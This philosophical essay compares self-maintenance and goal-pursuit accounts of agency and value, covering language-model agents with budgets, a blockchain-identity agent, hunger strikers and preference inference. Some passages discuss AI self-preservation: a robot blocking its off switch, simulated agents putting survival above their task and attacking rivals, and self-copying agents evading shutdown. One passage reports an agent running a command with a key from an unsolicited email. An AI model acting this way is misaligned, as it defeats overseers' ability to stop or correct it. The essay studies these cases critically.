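Organisms are also embodied in a way that algorithms aren't. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run any program. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that read and copy them. These enzymes fold into working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings, which the whole cell maintains. Putting a program in a robot doesn't remove this difference, because somebody else has to supply the sensors and motors.

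Finally, organisms live in what Savage called a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out which problems matter before they can solve them. An algorithm operates in a "small world", where its code and data specify every possible problem in advance. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can get from a small world to a large one, because searching for the relevant facts requires first determining where to look, which is itself a question about relevance.

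He concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents, and that we should call them algorithms. He expects artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, to come from a biological laboratory.

The large-world argument has held up worst. Jaeger wrote that a purely formal system has no double meanings, but Barandiaran and Almendros, who share his conclusion about agency, report that language models can explain jokes. The agents in the OpenLife experiment also had to deal with misleading information and ill-defined problems. One agent handled such a problem badly when it accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email.

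Jaeger could reply that the email still reached the program as numbers in a fixed format. But light reaches the brain as nerve impulses, and he allows that perception may involve some encoding. The remaining difference is that a body grows its own eyes, which is again a point about self-manufacture. Better performance won't remove it, but the difference rules out programs as agents only if a thing must make itself to have a goal, and people who hold the goal-pursuit view deny that.

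### List's case for artificial agents

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List takes the opposite side. He defines a belief as a state that represents how the world is, and a desire as a state that represents a result to bring about or ranks possible results. He thinks we have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with both. He compares the evidence for this with the evidence for gravity, which we believe in because theories that assume it explain so much.

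Some critics object that an AI system is only an algorithm underneath. List replies that a person is only cells underneath, yet can vote and keep promises, which no cell can do. A low-level description can be true without making the higher-level one false. For example, software engineers couldn't do their jobs if they talked only about electricity in microchips.

A more specific objection is that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or to differently worded questions, so its answers may not express any stable belief. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, so training might produce them. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found parts of language models that reliably track places and dates. This is good evidence that models represent facts, but maps do too, and List gives weaker evidence that models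 have stable goals.

His account of control suggests how to look for some. He says an intention causes an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it and would still have acted on it in other, similar circumstances. Suppose someone asks a language-model agent to find the cheapest flight to Rome. If changing "cheapest" to "fastest" changes which sites it searches and which flight it picks, and it keeps looking for low fares when one website is down, then the goal of finding a cheap flight explains its behaviour much better than a list of its steps.

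A language model that answers a single question is a marginal case of an agent on the goal-pursuit criterion, because saying that it has a goal adds little to saying that it gives the sort of answer people rate highly. A model that works towards a result with tools, and tries something else when one method fails, is an agent on most versions of that criterion. Neither is an agent on the self-maintenance criterion. Jaeger and List could agree about everything the flight-booking agent does, but Jaeger would say that the goal is the traveller's, while List could say that the agent has it too.

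### Agents on a budget

Masumori and colleagues wanted to build agents that act to keep themselves running. They cite the 2009 conditions as their standard and say that an autonomous agent, unlike a coding assistant, gets its norms from what it needs to continue existing.

Each of their agents is a language model surrounded by other programs. A timer starts the model, and the software gives it files from earlier sessions that record who the agent is and how it should act. The model can rewrite these files, so each session affects the next. Other programs link its memories by meaning, suggest actions, and review their results. Each call to the model draws money from a budget, and the researchers treat an empty budget as death.

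The agents started in late March 2026 with a fixed balance of $600. They could use websites, post on social media and take payments. None of them had earned enough to keep running by the time the money ran out, so from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that one agent, called sami, had compiled and published. This was the first money any of them had earned without a task from the researchers.

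The agents did become more active on their own. Masumori and colleagues counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous fifteen minutes. At first almost none of the messages were spontaneous. In late April the researchers deleted a standard instruction that said the agent had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation, and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of spontaneous messages then rose steeply. The researchers say they can't separate behavior that emerged on its own from behavior that the new description caused. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the budget gave the agents a concern for their own survival.

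They also found that the agents' unprompted writing became easier to tell apart as each agent developed its own interests, and they call this "individuation". But different interests don't show that the agents created themselves through their writing, any more than they would for two newspaper columnists. The individuality condition is about whether a system determines what belongs to it, which this measurement doesn't address.

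Masumori and colleagues say that the budget "makes persistence normative", but they don't claim that the agents meet the three conditions. They also don't claim that the agents are autopoietic or form a closed network of processes, and they acknowledge that the agents don't sustain themselves.

Even the claim about the budget seems too strong, because the budget is a derived norm. Running a language model does cost real money, but the researchers decided that an empty budget would count as death, and they changed the arrangement when the money ran out. Nobody can change the rules for a bacterium that runs out of sugar; they can only give it more sugar. And if an agent had "died", its files would have remained, and someone could have restarted it.

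An agent that earned enough to pay its own bills would be a harder case. If it stopped earning, it would stop running, however the researchers had defined death. In this it would be much like the thermostat that warms its own battery. The 2009 definition might count it as an agent, but Nave would still reject it because it doesn't make the computers it runs on.

The OpenLife agents fit the goal-pursuit criterion better than the self-maintenance one. When mass posting drew little response, they wrote less and chose more suitable platforms. Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent is roughly whether it changes its behaviour because that behaviour isn't having the desired effect. But the researchers selected these episodes from a long record, and it isn't clear whether the agents were pursuing money, readers or something else.

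### An agent whose weights come from its key

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) starts with individuality instead. His agent is a tiny neural network with 416 weights, not a language model. At each step it takes in five numbers, combines them with a memory of sixteen numbers, and outputs five more.

The agent's history is on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together so that no single computer can rewrite it. The agent has a private key, a secret number that its computer uses to sign messages. A fixed formula turns the key into the network's weights, and nobody trains them afterwards. At each step, the agent's computer submits a signature and a mathematical proof that the registered weights produced the new state. The blockchain rejects the step if the weights are different, as it did when Suzuki tried to substitute other weights. One run lasted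 2.36 days without a rejected step, though the computer running the agent had to resume twice.

In Suzuki's system, the blockchain records a single history for each registered agent. This avoids a problem that copied chess engines have, since nothing about a chess program determines how many engines there are. Some duplication is still possible, because anyone who copies an agent's key can act as that agent, and the same key could start a separate history under another program.

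But Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde asked for a system that marks *itself* off from its surroundings, and here a formula Suzuki chose and a network of other people's computers do that. Suzuki claims individuality only in the limited sense that the agent is identifiable and persists under its key, and says this is not self-production.

He then added a running cost. The agent has an account on a test network, where the currency is worth nothing. Suzuki put in 12,000,000 units, and the blockchain's program takes 10,000 for every step. It refuses to let the agent continue once the balance has fallen to 10,000,000. After 168 steps the account held

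12,000,000 − 168 × 10,000 = 10,320,000

which was enough for another 32. When Suzuki drained a different agent's account, the program did refuse its next step.

The cost is the same whatever the agent does, and the agent can't earn anything, so nothing it computes can change how many steps it lasts. No behaviour is therefore better or worse for it. In this respect it has less of a norm than a thermostat that turns up the heat when its battery weakens. Suzuki accepts that a stopping rule from outside isn't the agent's own norm. For the norm to be its own, the agent would have to produce the organisation whose survival set it.

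He also claims only first steps towards asymmetry. In one version, the agent starts each exchange by sending a query, but the partner that answers is cooperative. In the runs with a running cost, the operator held the key used to authenticate the agent's inputs.

Suzuki suggests that a language-model agent could have the same sort of identity if it signed a running record of its prompts and memories. It could then remain the same agent even if someone replaced the language model inside it. If it could also earn and spend money, it would be closer to what Masumori and colleagues were aiming for. Suzuki warns that if such an agent could also copy itself and guard its own key, the operator would lose the present means of stopping it. He thinks that before anyone adds these abilities, a group of overseers should have a way to pause such agents.

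### Survival as a means or as the source of goals

Both projects try to produce an agent by first giving a system something to lose. Many people who worry about AI expect the reverse, that an agent will first have a goal and then try to survive because of it.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, even if nobody had programmed them to. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess, which should try to avoid being turned off because it can't play chess when it's off. Nick Bostrom generalised the argument, saying that a few means, including survival and resources, serve almost any goal. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, survival is desirable on this view only because the system has to be working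 in nearly every future in which it reaches its goal.

Suppose a robot wins three games a day and will run for another hundred days unless its operator turns it off tonight. It could block the switch, but that would take a day. If its only goal is to win games, it will block the switch, because doing so leads to 3 × 99 = 297 wins and being turned off leads to none.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that this doesn't follow if the robot has other goals too. If it also valued respecting its operator's wishes as much as 500 wins, it would let itself be turned off. So even if survival helps with one goal, we can't predict what an agent will do unless we know what else it values and how much. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that these arguments picture an agent as pursuing one overriding goal, whereas language models learn from texts that express many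 different human goals and values. Omohundro's argument still gives a reason to expect a pressure towards self-protection, but other goals may outweigh it.

For Jaeger and the enactivists, an organism wants sugar because it has to keep rebuilding itself. Barandiaran and Almendros extend this to people by replacing the body with an identity. In their example, one of them is struggling to write a sentence correctly. He wants to get it right because he wants to contribute to philosophy, and that matters to him because he sees himself as a philosopher. In their view, his goals ultimately rest on preserving this identity.

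A robot might avoid being switched off because it must survive to reach its goal, or because its goals come from its need to survive. To distinguish the two, we need cases in which surviving and reaching the goal require different choices. Suppose the operator offers to replace the chess robot with a better one that will win six games a day. The robot should accept if it values its survival only as a means to winning. If its goals come from its need to survive, it should refuse, and perhaps give up chess if something else would keep it running. We could also look at what the robot does after reaching its goal. If its only goal is to win one particular game, it has no reason to stay on after winning, whereas a living thing that has just eaten goes on to do something else.

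A programmer could write an engine that valued its own continuation above everything else, and it would refuse the replacement and drop chess just as a self-maintaining system would. Survival would be a final goal for it, but one that somebody had given it. Behaviour in these tests can show that a system doesn't value survival merely as a means, but not that its goals come from its self-maintenance. To show that, we would have to look inside the system and find out whether it falls apart when it stops maintaining itself.

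Language models add a further complication because they learned from people, who mostly want to live. Masumori and Ikegami found in 2025 that language-model agents in a simulated world with scarce resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned task, and even attacked competitors. This would be strange if survival were only a means to completing the task. But it doesn't show that their goals came from a need to survive, since they may have behaved as characters in human writing do when food is short. Tests of whether models resist being switched off have the same problem.

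The OpenLife agents are some evidence against the survival-first order in current systems. Masumori and colleagues observed that language models that competently solve the problems they are given are markedly worse at finding and solving problems that affect their own persistence. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music while the researchers provided its allowance. Unlike a bacterium, which is good at very little except staying alive, these agents were good at many things but couldn't cover their own running costs.

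## Which criterion fits people as holders of values

The two criteria disagree about a chess engine, but both count an adult human as an agent. People also have values, and things can go well or badly for a person by her own standards. Anyone who wants to respect someone's values has to know who holds them and what they are.

Who holds values and what they value are separate questions. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger has no doubt that he has values, but she may not know whether he would refuse a blood transfusion. Someone who finds an unsigned will in an old desk can tell what its writer cared about without knowing who the writer was. The self-maintenance criterion is better for identifying who holds values, and the goal-pursuit criterion is better for allowing for the variety of things people value. Each has serious trouble with the other question.

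### Why things matter to someone

On the self-maintenance view, things matter to a person because she has to keep rebuilding herself. *Enactive and simondonian reflections on mental disorders* (García and Arandia, 2022) describes an organism's environment as never neutral for it, because its needs make events positive or negative. This would explain why it makes sense to console a person who loses at chess but not a chess engine that loses.

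Enactivists also have their best evidence in the case of people. Villalobos and Ward describe them as taking an "existentialist attitude". Like Jonas, they start from what being alive is like for us, and we experience ourselves as free agents who act on our own values. The critics object that enactivists then read human values into every other living thing. That is a good reason to doubt enactivist claims about bacteria, but not about people, because the experience they start from is our own.

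However, the experience shows only that things matter to us, not that they matter because our bodies have to replace their enzymes. Someone furious about corruption in a country she will never visit can't find a link to her metabolism by examining her anger, and there may be no such link.

### Dying for something

Some people's values lead them to their deaths. *Forging Life into a Weapon* describes a photograph of Sevgi Erdogan, a former political prisoner in Turkey, on the 250th day of her hunger strike, when she was close to death. She took part in the Death Fast Struggle, a hunger strike by political prisoners that lasted almost six and a half years.

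A woman who fasts for 250 days isn't acting on impulse, so her aims must conflict with the norms of her metabolism, as any hunger striker's do. The self-maintenance criterion may therefore correctly count her as someone to whom things matter, but her metabolism is a poor guide to what matters to her.

Enactivists could say that a hunger strike is a gamble, like an animal's swim across a dangerous river to reach food. This explanation fits strikers who expect the authorities to give in, but not those who carry on after they have stopped expecting to survive, or a father who pushes his child out of the way of a lorry knowing that it will hit him.

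They could also say that the father keeps his lineage going, as a salmon does when it spawns and dies. But then a couple who decide not to have children would be failing at something, even if they had thought carefully about it and were happy with the result. Judging by the survival of the individual would fault only the father, and judging by the survival of the lineage would fault only the couple, but most of us think they can all be living by their own values.

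### Habits, identities and practices

Most enactivists would reply that people have norms that don't come from metabolism. García and Arandia distinguish organic, sensorimotor and social dimensions of the human body, each of which can be partly autonomous and have its own norms. They add that other enactivists have recently proposed a linguistic dimension.

*Bringing Forth Within* traces sensorimotor norms, which are the norms of habits, to the conditions each habit needs to keep going. If a woman runs every morning, a week without running is a failure by the standard of the habit, even if it does her health no harm. This accounts for some values that have little to do with survival, but not for a fatal fast, which nobody can make a habit of and which ends every habit the person has.

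Appealing to personal identity works better. Barandiaran and Almendros traced a philosopher's goals to his wish to go on being a philosopher. Similarly, a hunger striker may see herself as a revolutionary and believe that giving in would end that identity, even though her body would recover.

How much a person can change without ceasing to be herself is a hard question for enactivists. In *Beyond Disintegration*, Stendera (2022) points out that a self-maintaining system has to keep changing to survive, but that too much change destroys it. She discusses Maturana and Varela's distinction between a system's organisation, the relations it can't lose without ceasing to exist, and its structure, the particular parts and relations that make it up at the moment. A cell that replaces its molecules changes only its structure. The distinction is less clear for people. A man who leaves the priesthood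 and marries may have lost part of his organisation or only changed his structure. Stendera asks whether disintegration must always mean death for beings as complex as we are, or can sometimes be a redefinition.

One problem with explaining the hunger striker by her identity as a revolutionary is that this identity doesn't survive her. By dying, she avoids outliving it more than she maintains it. After her death it exists only in other people's memories, and Jonas thought an identity that depends on other people's memories was the kind artefacts have.

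The other problem is that people often want to change who they are. Someone may have thought of herself as a smoker for thirty years and want to quit. If the norm is to preserve her present identity, quitting would be a failure. Enactivists could say that her true identity is the one she aspires to. But if they infer that identity from what she wants, it doesn't explain why she wants it.

Enactivists can also appeal to social norms. In *Situated Agency*, McGann argues that the norms of human action don't lie wholly inside individuals. He borrows examples from the philosopher Erik Rietveld. A tailor cutting cloth has to meet the standards of her trade, given the fabric, current fashions and the way tastes are likely to move. An architect looking at a model may feel that a door should be higher, without first forming a plan or consulting a rule, because he has learned the standards of his profession.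 McGann also reports an argument by De Jaegher and Froese that people can form some intentions only by interacting with one another.

On this account, a hunger striker's norms could come from a political movement that will outlive her and may even grow stronger through her death. But a movement can gain from someone's death whether or not she believes in the cause. If the movement's norms determined its strikers' values, a willing martyr and a frightened recruit pressured by her comrades would have the same values. The difference between these two people is one of the main things we want to know when we ask what someone values.

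*Linguistic Bodies* (2018), by Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and De Jaegher, offers a way to tell them apart. The book starts from encounters in which each person has aims but the encounter takes a course that nobody chose, as when two people keep blocking each other in a corridor. People learn to manage these tensions by correcting, asking, objecting and taking turns, and in time they learn to do the same with themselves. A child near a hot stove may use her father's words to tell herself to be careful. An adult has taken on many other people's ways of speaking, and she keeps arguing with them and altering them.

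On this view, a person makes a value her own partly through this continuing argument. The willing striker may have defended the fast to her family, her comrades and herself, whereas the recruit can only repeat what others told her. This is probably the best reply available to enactivists, but it gives self-maintenance a much smaller role. A tailor who ruins a lapel doesn't perish, and neither does tailoring. If a value is mine because I can argue for it, a being with nothing to lose could apparently have values too. To deny this, enactivists would have to say that words could mean nothing to such a being, which is as controversial as the criterion they are defending.

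### A smoker with too many norms

Suppose a smoker's doctor has told her to quit. She has always thought of herself as someone who doesn't take orders, her friends smoke together on a balcony, and she has promised her daughter she will quit. On the enactivist account, she has at least five sources of norms.

| Source of the norm | What it requires | The next cigarette is |
|---|---|---|
| Her body | Working lungs | A failure |
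| Her habit | Frequent repetition | A success |
| Her identity | Not taking orders | A success |
| Her friends | Joining in on the balcony | A success |
| Her promise | Stopping | A failure |

To know what a person values, we need to know which norms matter most to her. We can't learn that from the number of norms, or from the fact that each comes from something that sustains itself.

Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019) notice part of this problem in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*. If a habit sets its own norm, whatever keeps it going is good by that norm, and it is hard to see how any habit could be bad. They answer that a person's habits depend on one another and form a whole, and they define a bad habit as one that seriously impairs the person's well-being by overruling other habits relevant to the situation. Smoking would be a bad habit if it kept taking the woman away from her daughter's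 bedtime stories.

This is better than judging each habit separately, but it gives the wrong answer in some cases. For example, a man might nurse his dying mother for two years. Caring for her overrules his habits of sleeping, working and seeing friends, and his well-being suffers badly. By the definition, caring for her is a bad habit, although he may value it as much as anything he has ever done. The definition also relies on a person's well-being, so to apply it we must already know something about what is good for that person.

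García and Arandia accept that conflicting norms are normal. They think that a living being always has to manage tensions between its norms, and that a being with no tension left would be dead. In their view, the problem arises when someone can't transform these tensions and so has fewer possibilities open to her. They propose this as a way to understand mental disorders, and it may work well for that. It plausibly explains what is wrong with addiction, which narrows a person's life. But it can't rank values in general, because fasting to death, which ends all of a person's possibilities, would always rank last.

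### Whether bacteria hold values

If having to maintain itself is enough to make something a holder of values, then bacteria hold values. The hospital patient's body would also contain trillions of other value-holders, including the bacteria in his gut and perhaps his own cells. Enactivists must either accept this or require something more.

In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the American philosopher Paul Taylor described every organism as a "teleological center of life", whose activities tend towards preserving it and realising its good in its own way. He distinguished what is in a being's interest from what it takes an interest in, and thought a being could have a good of its own without taking an interest in anything. Drought is bad for a tree, for example, even though the tree doesn't want water. He also held that machines get their goals from the people who make them, whereas an organism's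 goals are its own. This is close to the enactivist distinction between derived and self-produced norms.

Taylor's position is less strange than it may seem, because he didn't think an organism has a claim on us merely by having a good of its own. His separate argument that organisms have inherent worth relies on an outlook on humanity's place in nature. So someone can agree with him that penicillin is bad for bacteria and still think a doctor owes the bacteria nothing.

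But having a good of one's own is different from having values. The smoker has a good in Taylor's sense, which includes healthy lungs. She also has views about what is worth having, and these may conflict with her good. The bacterium has a good but no such views. The self-maintenance criterion by itself seems to identify beings that have a good, a much larger group than beings that have values in the way people do.

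One way to narrow the group is to require the ability to feel. If a bacterium felt something when it met a poison, the poison might be bad from the bacterium's own point of view. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2025), Evan Thompson finds the case inconclusive both for the view that all organisms can feel and for the view that only animals can. So we don't yet know whether requiring feeling would exclude bacteria.

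Another way is to require that a being can reflect on its motives, like Frankfurt's smoker who wants not to want a cigarette. This excludes bacteria, but also babies and probably most animals. It would be odd to say that nothing can go badly for a dog in pain from its own point of view.

Barandiaran takes a position in between. He thinks a bacterium swimming towards sugar has "reasons" to do so, because it needs to eat, but that bacteria are a long way from having genuine intentions. He thinks human agency rests on several domains of organisation, including the biological, neural and social. That sounds right, but the case for treating people differently from bacteria depends on a detailed account of human autonomy, which he doesn't try to give in the paper.

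### Values with any content

The goal-pursuit criterion easily accounts for self-sacrifice. If the father values his child's life at 10 and his own at 6, and can save only one, he saves the child. The hunger striker values her cause above her life, and the childless couple prefer the life they have to one with children. A utility function can rank outcomes in any order, including outcomes in which the person is dead. The criterion can therefore attribute to people the values they actually have, without tracing those values to a self-maintaining system.

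The goal-pursuit criterion is worse than the self-maintenance criterion at identifying what holds values. A chess engine has a goal on most versions of the goal-pursuit criterion, so it would also have values if having a goal were enough. Most defenders of the criterion would probably say that values are a special kind of goal, but then they have to explain what makes values different from other goals.

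It is also hard to tell from choices how many holders there are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership is worth −1 to her, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. She gives full weight to whatever happens now, half to what comes one step later, and a third to what comes a step after that. This is a form of **hyperbolic discounting**, which they say fits human behaviour better than a constant rate of discounting. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth

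−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than the 0 she gets by going home. So she buys the membership. But now exercising is the next step, and it is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so she goes home.

Skalse and Abate point out that there is no longer a single clear sense in which one plan is better than another for her. We could describe her as one person with inconsistent preferences, or as two agents, each with consistent preferences, who take turns controlling one body, with the earlier one spending money to try to influence the later one. Both descriptions fit her choices. Under the self-maintenance criterion, the woman who bought the membership is the same agent as the woman who went home, because one body kept itself going throughout.

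### Two models of the same smoker

Even when we consider only one person, we may not be able to tell what she values from her choices. Suppose that each cigarette gives a smoker pleasure now and harms her health later, and that not smoking has a value of 0.

In Model A, she values the cigarette at 2 and the health she would lose by smoking it at 1, and she chooses rationally. Smoking is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so she smokes. In Model B, she values the cigarette at 1 and the health at 2, but when she decides, she counts future effects at only 0.3 of their value. Smoking then seems worth 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 to her, so she smokes here too.

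Both models predict the same behaviour, but they differ on what would help her. If a friend hides her cigarettes, she loses the pleasure of smoking but keeps her health, which leaves her worse off by 1 in Model A and better off by 1 in Model B. *Revealed preference*, the economists' method of inferring people's preferences from their choices, assumes that they choose rationally, so it would favour Model A. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the rate at which someone discounts the future is a free parameter. An observer who wants to infer her values has to assume a rate or estimate it from her behaviour.

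The observer could estimate it by asking her today about a cigarette for next month. In Model A, the cigarette is still worth 1, and she accepts it. In Model B, the pleasure and the harm both lie in the future, so she weights each by 0.3. The cigarette is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.3, and she refuses it. If she asks the friend to lock up next month's cigarettes, that counts in favour of Model B.

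Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that makes similar inferences. They note that we could predict the behaviour of a smoker who wishes to quit well and still misunderstand what she values. One of their simulated characters, Alice, sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Because the program infers preferences and biases together, it can conclude that someone like Alice prefers the café but gave in to temptation. Another simulated character chose doughnuts two times out of three. The program assigned a 59% probability to this character preferring the café, whereas a version that ignored temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

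Evans and colleagues also showed scenes like Alice's to 120 people, after giving them evidence that the character liked the café. Participants rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. The program's inferences therefore resemble people's, which is some reason to trust them, though it may only mean that the programmers and participants share the same assumptions about temptation.

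Model C, like Model B, fits both of her choices. In Model C, the smoker values the cigarette at 2 and her health at 1, as in Model A, but she worries too much when she plans ahead and counts the harm three times. A cigarette next month then seems to be worth 2 − 3 × 1 = −1, so she asks the friend to lock it up. A cigarette now is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so she smokes it. In Model B her mistake is smoking, and in Model C it is having the cigarettes locked up. Most of us would choose Model B, but we can't justify that from her choices alone.

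### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They explain a person's behaviour in two parts. The reward function represents what she values by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns these values into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. They then suppose that an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

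Even this observer can't rule out any values, because for any reward function, some planner produces exactly the person's behaviour from it. One such planner ignores the reward function and always does what the person does. McGregor and colleagues found a goal for every deterministic system by inventing a world in which its behaviour was ideal. Armstrong and Mindermann don't need to invent a world, because they allow the person to be irrational.

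The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. Here are five that fit the smoker.

| What she values | How she chooses | Why she smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette 2, health 1 | Picks the higher total | 2 − 1 = 1, more than 0 |
| Cigarette 1, health 2 | Picks the higher total, counting the future at 0.3 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, more than 0 |
| Cigarette 2, health 1 | Picks the higher total, but triples harms when planning ahead | 2 − 1 = 1, more than 0 |
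| Cigarette −2, health −1 | Picks the lower total | −2 + 1 = −1, less than 0 |
| Nothing | Smokes whatever her values are | Her values play no part |

The fourth explanation is Model A with every value reversed and a planner that looks for the worst option instead of the best. It takes only a few more words to describe than Model A, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer either. The same reversal works for any explanation of anyone's behavior. The explanation that a mother loves her children and plans fairly well is about as simple as the explanation that she hates them and plans in exactly the opposite way.

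The last explanation is an even bigger problem for choosing explanations by simplicity, because it is probably simpler than the truth. Any explanation of a person's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, and "She values nothing and behaves like this" contains hardly anything else. A reasonable explanation also has to say how large each of her biases is. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

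Acting on a wrong guess about a person's values could do severe damage. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if someone has no idea what another person values, then whatever he does, there is some possible set of values by which he loses at least half as much as anyone could lose. They were mainly concerned with AI systems that learn people's values by watching them, but the smoker's friend faces the same problem.

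They define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that does the job, and that length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation of the smoker was the shortest. They reply that such a language would be contrived, but there is no agreed test for contrivance. They also only conjecture that the reasonable explanation is more complicated than the others, and admit that their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. Their argument about reversed values is the most secure, since adding two minus signs is easy in any sensible language.

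People judge one another's values all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and say that nobody could learn them from observation alone. Asking the smoker what she values doesn't solve the problem. Her answer is more behaviour, and we take it at face value only because we assume that she knows what she values and is trying to tell us. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that the order of the questions can change people's answers about their values, and that Americans and Indians in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

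Skalse and Abate prove a related result for observers who make much stronger assumptions. If someone discounts the future hyperbolically, her choices generally don't reveal enough to identify the best course of action for her, even to an observer who knows exactly how her preferences lead to her choices. So a friend who knows about the smoker's weakness for immediate pleasure can't always work out from her choices how to help her.

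### Using one criterion for each question

Each criterion has trouble where the other does well, so we could use both. The self-maintenance criterion would identify who holds the values, and that person's preferences would show what the values are. The doctor does roughly this with her unconscious patient. She knows that he is a living human being, and asks his family what he would have wanted.

This combination excludes the chess engine, which has a goal but no stake in anything. It allows the hunger striker to value her cause more than her life, and it treats the woman who joined the gym as one person. It may also help with the reversed values, because an observer could assume that, other things being equal, people value what keeps them alive. The reversed explanation would then be unlikely, since it requires that the smoker hates food and eats only because she always does what she hates.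 Enough evidence must be able to overturn this assumption, or the observer would misread the hunger striker again.

It's less clear why the two criteria should fit together. A firm may have preferences but no body of its own to maintain, and a bacterium maintains itself but has hardly anything we would call preferences. Someone who combines the criteria can say that both are necessary, but she needs to explain why. Suppose a robot argued for its cause as well as any hunger striker and accepted its own destruction for it, but would otherwise have lasted for centuries without having to maintain itself. The combined view implies that the robot has no values. Defenders of the goal-pursuit view would say that this begs the question.

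The combination also doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A default in favour of survival may rule out reversed values, but it doesn't help much with Models B and C, because the smoker cares about her health in both. Choosing between them still requires an assumption about which of her choices is the mistake.

The opposite combination would use preferences to identify the holder of values and self-maintenance to determine what is good for her. It is simple to apply, and it gives the smoker's friend a clear reason to hide the cigarettes. But it would also imply that force-feeding a hunger striker serves her values, when it serves only her metabolism.

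### Making oneself by acting

On the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view, the two questions have one answer. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that a living thing is always making itself into what it is. A giraffe eats leaves, and the leaves sustain the body that eats them. People do this too, but they are also aware of their motives and can ask whether to act on them. A person who feels an urge to smoke has to decide whether the urge is a reason to smoke. In deciding, she commits herself to a principle about what counts as a reason for her. By acting on such principles, she makes herself a single agent instead of a collection of urges.

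Korsgaard thinks we get many of our reasons from our "practical identities", such as being a parent, a teacher or a citizen. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that some of these identities are so central to who we are that violating them can be as bad as death or worse. This account fits the hunger striker better than the enactivist appeal to identity did, because it doesn't require the striker's identity to outlast her. It's enough that giving in would mean acting against the principles that make her who she is.

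On this view, the smoker acts on her values if she smokes on a principle she accepts, perhaps that a shorter life with more pleasure is worth having. If the urge overpowers a decision not to smoke that she still accepts, her action is defective and less fully hers. This ranks the five norms in the earlier table by how they stand in her own decision. It also makes her values partly up to her, so they may be unsettled while she is still making up her mind.

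An obvious objection is that someone must already exist in order to make herself. Korsgaard replies that living things are always in this position, since no giraffe existed before the activity that makes it a giraffe. Enactivists say the same about cells, and it's a fair answer to the circularity objection. But David Enoch objected in 2006 that a person could ask why she should care about being an agent rather than something slightly different without an agent's commitments. This resembles the question of why going on is better for a bacterium than stopping. Korsgaard's defenders can at least reply that anyone who asks for a reason is already acting as an agent, though this reply doesn't work for a bacterium.

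Korsgaard's account also allows for values that we would rather people didn't have. G. A. Cohen raised the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, and who would feel that he had betrayed himself if he showed mercy. Korsgaard accepted that the code gives him real obligations, but argued that if he thought it through he would find a deeper reason to give it up. Allowing for such values is a weakness in an account of what people ought to value, but an advantage in an account of what they do value, since Mafiosi have values too.

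The bigger problem is that Korsgaard's account of human agency starts from reflection, which babies and most animals lack. She addresses this in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), arguing that things can be good or bad for animals that don't reflect on their motives, because these animals experience their lives from a point of view. So she, too, distinguishes a broad group of beings for whom things can go well or badly from a smaller group who choose the principles they live by. Her account also helps the smoker's friend less than it helps the smoker. The smoker can ask herself which principle she is acting on, but her friend has to infer it from what she says and does, and several principles will fit.
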